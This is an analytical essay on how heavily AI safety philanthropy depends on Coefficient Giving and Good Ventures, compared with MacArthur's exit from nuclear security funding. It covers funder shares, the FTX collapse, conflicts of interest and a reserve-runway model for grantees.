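AI safety depends on one funder even more than the nuclear field depended on MacArthur. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, provided about 70% of what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025, while MacArthur's share of nuclear philanthropy was about a third. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

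### Who pays for AI safety

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, has the most complete figures, though Manifund says many of them are best guesses. Manifund appears in its own list because it runs a platform for small grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
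| Longview | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |

Coefficient's share is 72% for 2025 and 54% for 2026. The 2025 share may be a little high, because $85 million of Coefficient's total came from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Without that fund, the share is 67%. The 2026 share is more likely to be too low. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had still not published a list of its AI safety grants by November, and Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. Leaving out the OpenAI Foundation alone raises Coefficient's share to 62%. These percentages exclude most government money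 and the safety research that AI companies pay for themselves.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that donors other than Good Ventures provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion Coefficient directed in 2025, across all its causes. If the mix was the same within AI safety, Tuna and Moskovitz provided about 58% of the field's funding that year.

Some of the apparent alternatives also rely on Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was built around the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but Moskovitz joined as a second donor in 2026 and is paying for $29.0 million of that year's $63.1 million main round. The fund's giving nearly doubled that year, and nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz, since Tallinn's $34.1 million is almost exactly what the fund recommended in 2025.

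The Astralis Foundation looks more independent. It pools money from over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. In September 2026, the German investor Jan Beckers promised another €50 million over three to seven years.

Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, proposes a stricter test than counting funders. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), he asks whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one stopped funding it. Hardly anyone could do this for Coefficient's biggest grantees. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems, is getting more than $70 million over two years, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Replacing that money would take more than half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's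 main round every year, and that round was meant for 114 organisations. Kairos, which brings new people into the field, raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient alone.

### Where the two fields differ

AI safety's income is growing fast, whereas the nuclear field had been losing funders for decades. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. If Manifund's forecasts are right, the other funders together will give about $850 million in 2026, more than the whole field received in 2025. A group that Coefficient dropped would have many more places to apply than a nuclear think tank had in 2021. But if Coefficient left the field, the field would lose over half its income, after hiring people in the expectation that the money would continue.

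More donors may be coming, since many employees of AI companies have become rich. Lewars estimates that charities could receive $37 billion or more. It's hard to know how much will reach AI safety, or when. *We need unhobbled donors*, an essay from May 2026, predicts that the money will arrive slowly and unevenly. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from donors new to the cause.

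AI safety is as hard to measure as nuclear security, because success in both means that a disaster doesn't happen. But Coefficient is less likely to leave for MacArthur's reason. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in the 2025 letter that it has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and that it has traditionally funded whatever clears a bar for cost-effectiveness. Coefficient has no equivalent of MacArthur's 2030 deadline, so it can't close a programme for being off course to meet one. Berger now wants his staff to take responsibility for whole problems, which is a small step towards MacArthur's approach. He also warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

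Technical researchers could also find work elsewhere. Berger says that some of the people Coefficient tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. If Coefficient left, many researchers could therefore stay in the field, which weakens the comparison with the brain drain that Toma feared. But the field would lose independence, because researchers who move to an AI company can still make its models safer but are less free to criticise it. Policy analysts would probably find fewer jobs at these companies.

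If philanthropic funding fell, governments could make up less of the loss in AI safety than in the nuclear field, where official spending is many times larger than philanthropy. The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, has over £27 million, but its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders. In the United States, a joint programme of two federal research agencies offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year. Governments also employ their own safety researchers, but these grants could replace little of Coefficient's $1 billion.

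The difference that worries me most is where the donors' wealth comes from.

MacArthur's fortune came from insurance and property, so a change in the nuclear industry would not have affected it much. Several AI safety funders own, or have owned, shares in the companies their grantees study. The clearest case is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns shares in OpenAI. Anthropic's announcement of its $124 million funding round in 2021 named Tallinn as the lead investor. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also took part. Schmidt now funds AI safety through Schmidt Sciences, and the Center has become Macroscopic. These investors may have since sold or given away their Anthropic shares.

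A crash in AI shares could make several of these funders cut back at the same time. If stalled AI progress caused the crash, the loss would matter somewhat less, because the work would also be less urgent. But shares can fall for other reasons, such as a price war, while the technology keeps improving.

Shares in AI companies also create a conflict of interest, since a donor may lose money if a grantee's policy proposal succeeds. Coefficient and Good Ventures responded in October 2026 by adopting a default rule that any equity they receive by investing in AI and biosecurity companies goes to the Against Malaria Foundation. The rule is sensible for their own investments, but it does not bind the AI employees and founders whose money the field hopes to attract.

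### Two earlier shocks

AI safety has already lost a major funder suddenly. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the staff of its Future Fund resigned within days and warned that many promised grants would go unpaid. Unlike MacArthur's grantees, who had more than two years to prepare, FTX's had no warning. Some also had to worry about money they had already received. The Alignment Research Center decided to return $1.25 million, and FTX's bankruptcy lawyers later sought information about $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety.

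Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024 was smaller and more like MacArthur's. Good Ventures announced it would leave a few areas, which made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one programme. It apologised to grantees and told them the decision did not reflect the value of their work. Its leaders felt overextended and wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies.

According to a commenter in the forum discussion *An update from Good Ventures*, the areas Good Ventures cut included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and "digital minds", the study of whether AI systems could have morally important experiences. Such cuts can be large for a grantee even when they are small for the funder. Good Ventures had supported much of the recent work of Rethink Priorities, a research group. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, the group reported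 that another donor, the Navigation Fund, would support its insect work through 2026. Rethink Priorities had raised some money for digital sentience but had no long-term commitments.

Moskovitz explained in the discussion that every area he funded also took up his attention and put his reputation at risk, so money was not the main constraint. He did not want to keep defending work he lacked conviction about. He worried, for instance, that digital minds research would make people think AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humanity. A lead funder can therefore leave an area for personal reasons that no evaluation of the grantees would reveal. Good Ventures has since become open, case by case, to some of the areas it had avoided.

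Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged his attempts to bring in other donors. He was not neutral, having lost funding himself, but Moskovitz largely agreed. Moskovitz wrote that having Good Ventures as sole funder got in the way of diversification, and that FTX's disappearance had made him "quite fixated" on the problem.

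### Who has drawn the lesson

Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* draws the clearest link between MacArthur's exit and AI safety. The Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations for use years or centuries later, paid the Peace and Security Funders Group $2,000 for Toma's analysis of the nuclear field. Founders Pledge, which advised on the grant, explained that the fund might one day step in if a major donor left a field such as nuclear security, biosecurity or AI safety.

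The fund was far too small for that. The grant was about 0.1% of its assets, which implies that the fund held roughly $2 million, less than a day of Coefficient's planned AI safety giving in 2026. Founders Pledge's other suggestion, a funding database for AI safety like the nuclear field's, was more practical. It would let donors see how large a gap was and who was in it. Manifund launched one in August 2026, and *Announcing Trace* reports that it covers $2.8 billion of grants, including some rough estimates.

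On Hear This Idea, Robichaud discussed what nuclear risk can teach us about other dangerous technologies, but he did not compare how the fields are funded. Lewars argues against relying on one funder, but his example is FTX. Coefficient Giving reached a similar conclusion about itself in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), acknowledging that it and Good Ventures were a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and asking others to correct their blind spots.

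### What a dominant funder does well

A large expert funder can move quickly. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. But Coefficient quotes up to three months for some open applications, and *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a pitch for a rival platform, says that big funders take months.

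Systems that combine many people's judgement can be slow and frustrating too. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, called the Survival and Flourishing Fund's application the most complicated he had ever seen. In the same conversation, Habryka said the fund had blocked fast grants to about 25 advocacy organisations that were counting on them. He guessed this delayed between $3 million and $10 million. Habryka was building a competing platform, but the head of the fund's operating company also admitted the 2026 round had caused confusion and delays.

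Lewars also concedes that new foundations would compete for the same few experienced grantmakers, and that two funders might unknowingly pay for the same work. Adding foundations could also make a harmful project more likely to go ahead, he grants, because it needs only one enthusiastic backer even if everyone else refuses. He proposes a handful of large funders who share information. This seems right, though Lewars sells advice to donors and acknowledges a conflict of interest.

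Small independent funders have also supported work that Coefficient missed. Coefficient admits that it was slow to expand technical safety research, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund with about one full-time employee, had already been supporting some. In 2023, four people making grants through Manifund gave $143,000 to start the research group Timaeus. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, of $160 million. Manifund chose this success to raise money, so it is weak evidence about the average small grant, but it does show how a second funder can help the first.

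### What protection would cost

Suppose an organisation spends $4 million a year, gets 60% of it from one donor and holds $2 million in reserve. If that donor leaves, the organisation is short by $2.4 million a year, so its runway is 10 months without cuts. If a linked donor who gives 20% also leaves, the shortfall rises to $3.2 million a year and the runway falls to seven and a half months. The table changes one assumption at a time, and only the lead donor leaves in every case except the linked-donor one.

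| Situation | Runway |
|---|---|
| Lead donor leaves | 10 months |
| Linked donor leaves too | 7.5 months |
| Spending has doubled, with the same reserve and shares | 5 months |
| Lead donor gave 40% instead of 60% | 15 months |
| Reserve is $4 million instead of $2 million | 20 months |
| Lead donor gives a year's notice and pays during it | 22 months from the announcement |

The third row matters for AI safety because organisations in the field are growing quickly. Kairos doubled in size in six months and planned to double again in the next six. A reserve that seemed adequate before such growth can end up covering only a few months of spending.

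Finding more independent donors takes staff time and can mean refusing money. Coefficient says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any one source. A group that follows this rule and has raised $1 million elsewhere can't accept more than $1 million from Coefficient. Small donors are unlikely to solve the problem. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, 2,171 people gave $1.5 million to its public fund in 2025, or about $690 each. Matching what Coefficient gave to AI safety that year would take nearly 600,000 such donors.

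Larger reserves delay useful work. In the example, the extra $2 million would pay for six months of research, and Coefficient thinks money is worth more now than in two years because organisations need time to hire, plan and expand. A donor who believes this will be reluctant to fund reserves. But an organisation that collapses halfway through an urgent project also wastes time, so a reserve of several months is easier to defend than one of several years.

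Long notice is the best option in the table for the grantee, since it adds a year without requiring any savings. But the donor gives up the freedom to move money to something better. Coefficient's multi-year grants already provide some notice, such as the three years promised to the research group Epoch AI. However, many large grants made in 2026 may end at about the same time, and if Coefficient then left, their recipients would all need new donors at once.

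Tapering final grants would be expensive at this scale. MacArthur's $30 million capstone equalled about 1.8 years of its earlier nuclear giving. Giving 1.8 years' worth of grants would cost Coefficient about $1.8 billion at its 2026 rate. FTX could not have afforded a taper, so this precaution works only when a donor leaves by choice.

Funders can also set goals for prevention, such as getting a company to fix a dangerous flaw because of a grantee's test. This would protect useful work from a board that looks only at whether the world is becoming more dangerous. It would also make weak grants easier to excuse, unless the funder pays someone independent to check whether the company would have fixed the flaw anyway.
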